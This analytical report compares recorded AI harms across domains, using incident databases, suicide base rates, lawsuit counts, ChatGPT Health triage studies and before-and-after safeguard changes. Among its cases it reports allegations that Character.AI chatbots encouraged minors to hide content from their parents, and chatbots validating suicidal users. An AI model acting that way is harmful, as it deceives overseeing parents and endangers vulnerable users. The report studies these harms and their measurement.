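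### Deaths by domain in early 2025

Tuovinen's survey comes closest to a ready-made count of deaths by domain. Around March 2025 he searched three public databases for words such as "fatal", "kill" and "suicide", then sorted the results into themes.

Robots were the largest theme, with more than 50 incidents, but many of these had little to do with AI. Industrial robots usually follow ordinary programs, and a surgeon controls a surgical robot remotely. Within this group, well over 30 incidents were fatal accidents with partly or fully self-driving vehicles. About 15 incidents involved military uses, and in almost all of them a person had decided to attack. Only two were suicides after conversations with a chatbot.

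The other cases fit neither side of the claim, so they are easy to overlook. They include deaths after people followed a navigation app's directions, a teenager's death in a police raid linked to a gunfire detection system, and a program that ranked patients waiting for a liver transplant. Several involved social media feeds that allegedly promoted self-harm. Tuovinen notes that AI's role in some of these is unclear. He sorted all the cases himself and describes the survey as tentative, so the totals are approximate.

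### How the record has changed

By November 2026, news reports and lawsuits had linked chatbots to at least 16 suicides. At least four of these had already happened when Tuovinen searched, but he found only two, so part of the apparent increase since his search is due to delayed reporting. A 13-year-old girl in Colorado died in November 2023, but her case became widely known only later. The parents of a woman who died in February 2025 did not find her conversations with ChatGPT until five months after her death.

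People who had consulted chatbots also killed, or allegedly killed, at least 19 others, including the eight victims at Tumbler Ridge. Many of these killings would probably have happened without the chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot how to dispose of a body, for example, has usually already decided to kill.

In warfare, the Minab strike alone killed at least 157 people, about four times as many as all these chatbot cases together. Tuovinen also mentions the Israeli army's use of AI to identify targets in Gaza. He found it difficult to say how much of the controversy over that software was about AI and how much was about the high number of civilian deaths. Attributing even a small share of those deaths to the software would put warfare far ahead of every other domain.

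### What the incident databases contain

The broader databases count all kinds of harm, most of it not fatal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Before 2022 the total had stayed below 100 a year. The OECD's monitor reached 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The OECD's count is higher mostly because its software collects news stories in many languages, while human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database.

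MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes the AI Incident Database's entries and sorts them by type of risk. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, report the totals as of 10 June 2026:

| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
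| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |
| Total | 1,498 | 100% |

The top row is mostly fraud and scams, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which runs the tracker. More of the database's incidents involve deepfake videos than any other use of AI. This challenges the claim as usually stated, because a scammer's victim is often not using a chatbot or an agent. Weak defences may well have contributed, but some of those defences belong to social media companies and banks.

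The human-computer interaction category, which covers people relying too much on AI, has only 42 incidents. That is not the total for chatbot harms, because each incident is assigned to only one category. A shooting planned with a chatbot's help could be under malicious actors, and a chatbot's false answer under misinformation. In the three months Atherton reviewed, the database added 11 incidents about chatbots and violence, self-harm or similar dangers.

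A breakdown by type of system is more useful to a forecaster. Paligo, which sells technical documentation software, analysed 1,406 incidents from the same database up to March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that software with no physical device, such as chatbots, deepfake tools and social media feeds, was involved in 49%. Vehicles and mobile robots accounted for 15.1% and weapons for 1.9%. Paligo used keyword searches where the database had no labels, and the analysis served as publicity for the company, so small differences mean little. The order is still almost the reverse of Tuovinen's, in which vehicles came first and chatbots last. Software accounts for the largest share of recorded incidents, but few of those incidents kill anyone.

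A forecaster might try to fix this by counting only incidents the tracker rates as severe, but people do not apply its severity scale consistently. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two expert reviewers rated ten incidents, each for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some language models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but this is weak evidence that the models are reliable because the experts agreed so little. Deaths are easier to identify than "severe" harm, which is a good reason to count them separately.

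### Why these totals are not rates

A database records only some of the harms that occur, so its total depends on three things:

recorded harms = exposure × harms per unit of use × share recorded

Only the middle term measures how dangerous a system is, and the other two differ enormously between domains.

Growth in use alone could explain the rise from 233 to 362 incidents. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and more than 800 million by November 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI faces seven lawsuits alleging ChatGPT linked to suicides* (2025). If overall AI use grew at a roughly similar rate, incidents per user fell. Data from the OECD's monitor suggest a similar pattern, since incidents have declined as a share of all AI news. Neither comparison shows that AI became safer, because the share of harms that reporters and editors notice may also have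 changed.

That share depends partly on what editors decide to look for. Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters in the AI Incident Database as measures of how often harms occur. After noticing reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo, he searched back through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 entries in that batch are about Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. A similar search through Indian or Brazilian local news might turn up hundreds. The same batch includes older robotaxi and chatbot cases, so a jump in either category may only mean that an editor added old cases.

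Most of the data comes from the press, which covers some harms more than others. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 reported incidents involving children. The most common harm was sexualisation, with 316 cases, often fake nude images of real children. They caution that this ranking reflects what gets reported. Reporters and courts pick up sudden events with an identifiable victim and a possible legal claim, while a child's slow slide into dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event to report.

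Relying on news reports probably distorts the comparison between domains most in medicine. A suicide with a saved conversation or a car that hits a pedestrian makes a clearer and more shocking story than a scanning program that misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients, even if the program shortens more lives. A news-based count will therefore make medical AI look safer than it is. Stanford HAI adds that the AI Incident Database favours English-language media and prominent cases, so it also covers harm from American products better than harm from Chinese ones.

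Mandatory reports create the opposite distortion. The FDA has received at least 100 reports about TruDi since the company added AI, while Atherton's batch has one entry about it. The difference between FDA reports on devices and news reports on chatbots mainly reflects the reporting rules. Suppose two domains each have 100 serious harms a year. If mandatory reporting reveals 60 of them in one domain and journalists find three in the other, the better-regulated domain looks 20 times as dangerous.

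Companies voluntarily report few of the AI incidents they are involved in. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). A low figure is unsurprising because these filings exist to inform investors, but it shows how much the public record depends on reports from outsiders.

Deaths are probably undercounted more for chatbots than for cars. The police attend nearly every fatal crash, and American companies must report those involving driver assistance. After a suicide, the family may not know that a chatbot was involved or be able to unlock the phone. Publicity and lawyers' advertising raise the count, however, by bringing forward cases that the chatbot may have had little to do with. The known total can therefore include some deaths that a chatbot did not cause and still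 miss many that it did.

### The suicide base rate

Most people who die by suicide would have died without AI, and as more people use chatbots, more of those who die will have used one. The worldwide rate is about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. More than a billion people now use AI. If they had the same risk as everyone else, the number of suicides among a billion users, with no effect from AI at all, would be

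1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 a year

If chatbots changed the suicide rate among their users by 1%, there would be 900 more or 900 fewer deaths a year. Either is plausible, because a chatbot can agree with a desperate person that life is hopeless, but it can also keep them company at night and persuade them to call a crisis line. The base rate varies with users' ages and countries, and is about 50% higher in the United States, but the argument does not depend on its exact value.

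Talking to a chatbot about suicide is also common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does, and their families will find conversations that look like strong evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

Dozens of lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides, because people sue over deaths and not over suicides that a chatbot prevented. Suppose that in one year chatbots contributed to 500 suicides that would not otherwise have happened and prevented 1,400. The net effect would be 900 fewer deaths, but 500 families would still have a true complaint. If the chatbots had prevented none, the net effect would be 500 more deaths, but the lawsuits would look the same.

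The number of lawsuits also doesn't show whether chatbots have increased suicides. The 16 known suicides occurred over more than three years, while a 1% rise would mean 900 extra deaths a year. That gap isn't evidence against such a rise, because most of the extra deaths could be among people whose families never saw the conversations. The lawsuits aren't evidence for a rise either, because among the 90,000 deaths expected each year without one, it would be easy to find 16 people who had talked to a chatbot about suicide.

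National suicide statistics are too noisy to show where AI harm comes first. Suicides in the United States rose by almost 5% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, but a small effect on suicides would be hard to detect. Italy has roughly 4,000 suicides a year, or about 330 a month, and chance alone commonly moves a monthly count of that size by about 18, while a 1% effect would change it by about three.

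A proper trial would compare two large groups of users, for example by giving one group a new safeguard some months before the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of evidence, each group would need approximately this many deaths:

2 × (2.8 ÷ size of effect)²

Detecting an effect of 1% (0.01) would require 156,800 deaths in each group. At 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, each group would need about 1.7 billion people for a year, which is not feasible. For an effect of 10%, each group would need 1,568 deaths, or about 17 million people. A company the size of OpenAI has enough users for that, but it would need to match them to death records, which raises serious privacy problems. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is easier, but lonely or depressed people may turn to chatbots more often, which would make the chatbots look harmful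 even if they were not.

Researchers could find out whether chatbots have a large effect on suicide, but probably not whether they have a small one. With this many users, even a small effect would mean hundreds of deaths.

A lawsuit can establish what happened to one person. If a court found on good evidence that a particular chatbot contributed to a particular death, that would be enough for a forecast about where the first proven harm will occur, but not for one about where AI does the most harm overall. The driverless taxi figures are more useful for the second forecast because Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes the crashes its cars avoid as well as the ones they have.

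### Harm per unit of use

Dividing known harms by use is the obvious way to compare the domains, but nobody has published all the figures it requires, so the table uses the best available. The rates rest on very different standards of proof, so they indicate orders of magnitude at most.

| Domain | Known harm | Use | Rough rate | Main figures missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software (Minab) | One strike on a school, at least 157 deaths | More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Up to one such strike per 1,000 targets | How many targets came through Maven, and how often officers make the same mistake without it |
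| Driver assistance (Tesla, US, 2018–23) | At least 13 fatal crashes, from an official analysis | At most about 11 million car-years | At least 1.1 per million car-years | Miles with Autopilot on, by type of road |
| Driverless taxis (Waymo) | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers | More than 270 million miles | Too few miles to estimate deaths | Several hundred million more miles |
| Consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, 2025) | Nine alleged suicides | More than 800 million weekly users by November | About 0.01 per million users a year | Hours of use, users' underlying risk, unreported deaths |
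| Consumer agents | No publicly attributed death | Unknown | None | Number of users and of actions |
| Medical devices (TruDi) | At least ten reported injuries | Unknown | None | Number of operations |
| Aviation, learned AI in critical functions | None | Almost none | None | Any substantial use |
| Aviation, MCAS | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Roughly 500,000 flights | About four crashes per million flights | Few, but MCAS is probably not AI |

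The Tesla figure comes from NHTSA's count of 13 fatal crashes over about five and a half years. Tesla recalled about two million cars in 2023. If all of them had been on the road for the whole period, the total would be 11 million car-years and the rate would be a little over one fatal crash per million car-years. Fewer were on the road for most of that time, so the real rate was higher.

On these figures, driver assistance looks about 100 times as dangerous per user as ChatGPT, but much of that gap comes from which users are counted. Eight of the nine suicides were in the United States, and most ChatGPT users live elsewhere. Deaths in other countries are less likely to reach an American court or newspaper. If one user in six is American, the American rate is eight deaths among about 133 million people, or 0.06 per million. Driver assistance is then about 20 times as dangerous per user.

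Measuring use in hours narrows the gap further. In July 2025, some 700 million people sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to a paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists. At a minute per message, an average user spends about 22 hours a year with the chatbot. If a Tesla driver has Autopilot on for 100 hours a year, the rates are about 11 fatal crashes and three suicides per billion hours. The ratio has fallen from 100 to about four, but the one minute and 100 hours are guesses that could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

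Either chatbots or driver assistance could therefore rank higher, depending on how many deaths chatbots have contributed to without anyone making the link. The worldwide suicide rate is 9 per 100,000, or 90 per million. One extra death per million users would bring chatbots roughly level with driver assistance per user, but it would raise that rate by only about 1%, which is too little for any feasible trial to detect.

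None of these rates subtracts any deaths the system prevented. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or some 140 for every million vehicles. If Autopilot prevented even 1% of the deaths its cars would otherwise have been involved in, it could save more lives than were lost in the 13 fatal crashes. Tesla has not published enough data to show whether it does.

Harm rates for medical devices are hard to calculate because the number of uses is unknown. Ten injuries would be a rate of one in 500 if surgeons had used TruDi in 5,000 operations, but one in 50,000 if they had used it in 500,000. Studies have also found major complications in roughly 0.3% to 1% of sinus operations, so 2,000 operations could easily produce ten without any fault in the navigation system. Damage to a carotid artery is much rarer, which makes the two strokes harder to attribute to the ordinary risks of surgery.

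Dividing by users also assumes that the users are the people at risk. Often other people are, such as the classmates in fake nude images whom Jiao and colleagues describe, or the victims at Tumbler Ridge. A car whose driver chose to use Autopilot can also kill a pedestrian. Population might be a better denominator than users for these harms.

A record of zero deaths is stronger evidence of safety when a system has been used more. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if *n* uses produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Zero deaths in 30 million flights would put the rate below about one in 10 million, while zero deaths in 3,000 flights would only put it below about one in 1,000. For learned AI in the critical functions of airliners and reactors, *n* is close to zero. Consumer agents have certainly had much more use, but no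 one has published a total.

### Whether the ranking changes

The domains rank differently depending on what one counts. The table omits medical devices, aviation and nuclear power because the figures needed to rank them either do not exist or are not informative enough.

| Measure | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported incidents (Paligo's analysis) | Software without a physical device, including chatbots | Vehicles and mobile robots | Weapons |
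| Fatal incidents around March 2025 (Tuovinen) | Vehicles | Military uses | Chatbots |
| Known deaths, including later cases | Warfare | Cars and chatbots, too close to rank | – |
| Known deaths per unit of use | Warfare | Driver assistance, probably | Chatbots, probably |

The first row gives the claim some support because software leads by a wide margin, though much of that software is deepfake tools and social media feeds. The three rows about deaths are less favourable to the claim. Consumer chatbots do not lead in any of them, even though an allegation is enough for a chatbot death to count, while several of the vehicle cases are backed by official investigations.

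Warfare ranks first both by deaths and by use, which fits a ranking of all domains by their defences, but its lead depends heavily on one event, Minab. Without it, the remaining evidence would be about 15 incidents from Tuovinen's survey, some of which involved remotely controlled weapons with no AI, and the unresolved question of Gaza.

Setting the threshold at death also affects which sector ranks first. Robodebt wrongly claimed money from more than 400,000 people, far more than the number of victims in all the fatal cases combined. If financial harm on that scale counted as serious enough, and any automation counted as AI, public benefits would have the most victims.

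## Testing whether weak defences explain the pattern

Consumer chatbots do not rank first in any count of deaths, but plaintiffs in lawsuits blame them for a growing number, and software without a physical device accounts for about half of recorded incidents. Weak defences are one possible reason, but at least four others fit the same record and lead to different forecasts. For example, if heavy use is the main cause, harm will occur with whatever product users adopt next, even if it has strict rules.

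### Five explanations

| Explanation | How it works | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | Lightly governed domains let more dangerous failures through. | Harm per use falls when somebody adds safeguards, even if users and tasks stay the same. |
| Heavy use | More people use chatbots, so more of them come to harm. | Products under the same rules have similar harm per user. |
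| Exclusion | Strict regimes keep AI out of dangerous functions. | Harm appears in a strict domain soon after its regulator lets AI in. |
| Vulnerable users, open-ended tasks | Chatbots attract lonely or ill people and will discuss almost anything. | Harm is concentrated in certain groups and kinds of conversation, even within one product. |
| Easier counting | Conversations leave a written record, and journalists and lawyers look for it. | The gap between domains shrinks once somebody searches equally hard in each. |

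All five explanations can be true at once because they affect different parts of the calculation. Heavy use and exclusion change exposure, vulnerable users raise the number of dangerous failures per use, weak defences raise the share of those failures that get past them, and easier counting changes only how much harm is recorded.

The lawsuits allow a rough test of heavy use. By November 2025, a blog that tracks AI litigation had counted eight product-liability suits against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, while Character.AI reported around 3.5 million daily visitors in 2024, according to Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*. The number of suits per million users was therefore about

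ChatGPT: 8 ÷ 800 = 0.01

Character.AI: 5 ÷ 3.5 = 1.4

That is a 140-fold difference. Daily visitors and weekly users are different measures, but even if Character.AI had five times as many weekly users as daily visitors, the gap would be almost 30-fold. Both companies operated under the same American laws, so neither heavy use nor the strength of the rules can explain it. Character.AI appealed particularly to young people and offered them characters to form relationships with, which fits the explanation about vulnerable users. Its own safeguards may also have been weaker, and publicity about the first case may have prompted others.

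### Chatbots and approved devices in health care

Health care is the best place to compare strong and weak defences because approved devices and general chatbots serve related needs. A patient with a worrying symptom may have a scan that FDA-cleared software helps to read, or may describe the symptom to ChatGPT. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI's own analysis, reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

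#### ECRI's ranking

ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) ranks the misuse of AI chatbots first, ahead of sudden losses of hospital computer systems and counterfeit medical products. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes chatbots that invented body parts and suggested wrong diagnoses. When ECRI tested one chatbot, it answered that an electrosurgery electrode could be placed over a patient's shoulder blade, which would have put the patient at risk of burns.

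ECRI bases the ranking on expert judgement, not a count of injuries. Its staff nominate hazards, and its experts then weigh how severe, common, widespread and hard to notice each one is, whether it can be prevented, and how much publicity it is likely to get. Every listed hazard must be preventable to some degree, but any one of the other criteria can be enough to include it. A forecaster who cites both the ranking and the number of news reports may therefore be counting the same publicity twice.

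ECRI also tested only general chatbots, not products designed for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The top hazard in ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* was AI-enabled health technology in general. The new ranking reflects informed opinion that chatbots now need more attention than approved AI devices, but it doesn't show that chatbots injure more patients.

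#### The ChatGPT Health triage study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage, meaning its judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only the symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. Three doctors decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department.

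The team presented each description in 16 variations, changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles such as a lack of insurance, or having a friend or relative play down the symptoms. This gave

30 × 2 × 16 = 960 responses

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly on the most and least urgent ones. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it advised 65% to see a doctor, though it never sent any of them to an emergency department.

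The figure of 51.6% comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives

33 ÷ (64 + 128) = 17%

so the headline figure depends a great deal on which emergencies the researchers chose.

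The findings on suicide are more worrying. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, and ten of them didn't trigger the banner in any variation. For one patient, who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only his symptoms, and in none when it added normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger. ChatGPT Health still advised him to see a doctor within 48 hours, which the doctors had rated as acceptable.

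An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gives a misleading picture of how ChatGPT performs in real use.

A partial replication supports OpenAI's objection to the format. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions to six other leading models. On the four emergency descriptions, the rate of insufficiently urgent advice varied with the format:

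| Format | Too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer must be a letter from A to D | 17% |
| Patient's own style of wording, free answer | 50% |
| Patient's own style of wording, answer must be a letter | 21% |

Many of the free answers told the patient to get seen that day and to go to an emergency department if, say, a glucose reading was high. The scorers had to reduce each answer to one letter, and they usually chose the letter for 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who audited some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case was a clear emergency.

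The replication does not show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies well, because it did not test that product, and most answers to one version of the asthma case put the patient below the emergency level in every format. But 51.6% is not the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives ChatGPT Health 40 million daily users, but that number is for ChatGPT as a whole, and Axios published it two days before ChatGPT Health launched.

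#### Other tests, and what is missing

Chatbots have done better in some other tests. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%). Of all the chatbots' errors, 97% were on the side of caution. The cases were written descriptions that gave each chatbot all the relevant facts in one message, which a real patient in crisis might not do.

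In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk breathing problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. None of these products had to pass an official medical review before release, yet Grok made almost three times as many of these errors as ChatGPT. A company's own choices can evidently affect safety a great deal even under the same rules, so a forecaster who looks only at the rules will miss much of the difference.

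None of these studies includes an approved device, but *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a 2023 study of 37 emergency patients, includes software built to check symptoms. Ada gave unsafe advice in 5 cases, WebMD in 7, ChatGPT 3.5 in 15, and ChatGPT 4.0 in 8. The new version of ChatGPT nearly halved the number of cases with unsafe advice without any change in the law, and had only three more than Ada.

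A fair test would use an approved device and a chatbot with the same patients and track what happened to them. That would be hard to arrange because most approved devices do something narrow, such as flagging bleeding on a brain scan, and a professional sees the result. Chatbots nearly always combine weak rules, open-ended tasks and the lack of a professional, so we can't tell from health care how much each contributes to harm.

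The comparison does show how heavy use can produce many harms even if most answers are good. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each day has an emergency, that ChatGPT gives 5% of them too little urgency, and that one in ten of those would otherwise have gone to hospital in time:

40,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 200 people a day

Every figure except the 40 million is invented, and the calculation leaves out people whom ChatGPT persuades to go to hospital when they would otherwise have stayed at home.

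The triage study also shows how some AI harms are counted more easily than others. The OECD's monitor lists it as an AI incident, under the title *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage*, and includes death among the types of harm, although every patient in the study was imaginary. The AI-written explanation for another entry, *ChatGPT Linked to Mental Health Crises, Suicides, and Emotional Dependence*, cites wrongful-death lawsuits as confirmation that ChatGPT directly caused harm. A poor accuracy result for a program that reads scans would probably get too little press coverage to enter the monitor.

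### Before and after new safeguards

The effect of weak defences is easier to test by comparing one product before and after its maker adds a safeguard, because most users and tasks stay the same. Two companies made large changes in October and November 2025.

#### ChatGPT's answers to people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's main model and estimates how many people it might affect. The "before" figures in the table are for the previous version of GPT-5, but the clinicians compared the new version with the older GPT-4o.

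| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Answers that met OpenAI's standard in difficult tests, before and after | Reduction in undesired answers, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that, in actual use, answers below its standard had fallen by 65% for the first two kinds of distress and by about 80% for emotional attachment.

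These are probably real improvements, but OpenAI decided what counted as a good answer, designed the tests and chose what to publish. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because they came from people rather than the company's automated scoring, though the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues found ChatGPT Health's crisis banner unreliable a few months after the update, which suggests better answers in one set of tests do not guarantee every safeguard works.

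A better answer prevents harm only if the person reads it, believes it and acts differently. OpenAI says ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Someone who dislikes a more careful answer can also switch to another chatbot. To show that the update reduced harm, OpenAI would have to compare deaths, hospital admissions or self-harm among its users before and after the update, and it has published no such comparison.

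The lawsuits cannot supply the missing evidence. Bernard and Hendrix list 13 complaints that states and private plaintiffs filed against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, a year after the update. But people often sue long after the harm, and Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a large settlement with Meta in August had encouraged the states to pursue technology companies. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, when the new safeguards were in place, but a single death cannot show whether such deaths have become rarer.

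#### Character.AI and under-18s

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). If the ban worked, it should have reduced harm to minors more than improving the chatbots' answers could, because it removed the conversations altogether. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's enforcement as weak and notes that young people can sign up with a false age.

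The number of users is known only roughly. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) cites 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had declared an age under 18. At about 7 suicides per 100,000 a year, a plausible rate for American teenagers, roughly 150 deaths a year would be expected among that many people. Comparing one year before the ban with one year after could then reliably detect only a change of about a third or more. Hospital visits for self-harm would be a better measure because they are far more common.

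Nobody has published either figure, and Character.AI may not be able to. The company was in bankruptcy by October 2026, when 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attorneys general allege that its chatbots exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct and encouraged them to hide content from their parents.

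The only before-and-after evidence on users' distress points to short-term harm. Do and colleagues studied what people wrote on Reddit before and after 30 occasions when companies shut down, restricted or changed AI companions, including Character.AI's ban. Across these events, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. The rise in suicidal expression was larger when the change removed more of what had sustained the relationship.

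This study measures the language of people who post on Reddit, and an angry community may use more despairing words without being in more danger. The study probably also exaggerates the effect, because it counted changes short of a complete loss of access only if users had reacted badly. Its result is an average across many products, not a result for Character.AI's teenagers. Still, it shows that a safeguard can cause distress. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported protections for minors but objected to losing something that helped them through hard moments. They wanted alternatives and time to adjust.

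#### A clearer case from aviation

The best before-and-after evidence that defences matter comes from the 737 MAX, which had two MCAS crashes in roughly 500,000 flights. Since Boeing added the second sensor check and airlines retrained their pilots, it has flown several million times without a known MCAS crash. At the old rate of four per million flights, there would have been at least a dozen crashes.

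Comparable evidence for chatbots would require a harm as easy to recognise as a crash and a good count of how often people use them. MCAS is probably not AI, and the strict regime that produced the fix had first allowed the fault. The case therefore supports the idea that safeguards prevent harm, but it does not support ranking domains by how strict their rules are.

### The disasters behind today's regimes

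Strict rules may also result from harm. In 1937 the American company S. E. Massengill sold an antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company had not tested the mixture's safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Most medical devices were not subject to a similar review until 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had caused serious infections and several deaths.

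Aviation regulation also tightened after disasters. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing all 128 people on board. In 1958, after further collisions, Congress created the agency that became the FAA. The NRC already licensed reactors before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but afterwards it required better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. No deaths have been firmly attributed to that accident, so a regime can also tighten after a near disaster.

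A regime's age therefore partly reflects earlier harm, which creates two problems for the claim. The first is that it is circular. If a disaster usually has to happen before a domain gets strict rules, the first serious harm in most domains will come while the rules are weak. That is true of patent medicines and early airliners as well as chatbots, and it doesn't help a forecaster predict which of several domains with weak rules will see harm first.

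The other problem is that dangerous technologies tend to have stricter safety regimes, so a simple comparison makes those regimes look less useful than they are. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients in ordinary wards because they are sicker, not because intensive care harms them.

Reverse causation, in which harm leads to stronger defences, is already visible in consumer AI. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, and within 15 months both companion-chatbot laws were in force and the company had restricted minors. A grade based on today's rules can therefore be out of date by the time the next harm occurs.

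### What strictness costs

A strict regime can prevent harm by keeping a product off the market, but people then lose its benefits. Suppose that an untested medical chatbot would prevent 300 deaths a year and cause 100, and that two years of testing would reduce the second number to 20. The net benefit would rise from 200 lives a year to 280, but the delay would cost

2 × 200 = 400 lives

and the safer product would need five years on the market to make up for it. These numbers are invented. If the untested product caused 400 deaths a year instead of 100, the delay would save lives from the start. The difficulty is that regulators often can't tell which case they face until somebody has done the tests.

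People also turn to alternatives when an approved product is unavailable or expensive. ECRI expects hospital closures and higher costs to push more patients towards chatbots. Fortune (2026) made a similar prediction about Americans who lost their health insurance when federal subsidies expired. Stricter FDA rules for symptom checkers could therefore send patients to general chatbots, which can answer the same questions without meeting those rules.

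Something similar may happen with companion chatbots. Do and colleagues describe a survey of 58 users of Soulmate, an AI companion that its developer shut down. Many of them tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Teenagers who lose access to Character.AI may do the same, possibly on a service with fewer safeguards. If so, harm would fall in the domain that became stricter and rise in one that remained lax. This would look like strong support for the claim, even if total harm had not changed.

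Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do. That seems reasonable for products that advise people whether to go to hospital. But the rule would have to cover general chatbots that give the same advice, or it would mostly give companies a reason not to call their products medical.

### How well each explanation holds up

The explanation with the strongest support is that safety regimes keep AI out, but that support is mainly for aviation and nuclear control, where learned AI does almost nothing critical. Medicine provides a partial check because its regulator allowed AI in. Reports of injuries followed, but nobody has established that the AI caused them.

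Heavy use almost certainly explains much of why chatbots produce so many incidents in total, but it can't explain why Character.AI attracted far more lawsuits per user than ChatGPT. That gap is moderately good evidence that vulnerable users and emotional conversations matter, though weaker company safeguards could have produced some of it.

Some harms are easier to count than others, which clearly distorts the record. But this makes chatbots look worse only compared with medical software, and probably makes them look better compared with cars, so it can't explain the whole pattern.

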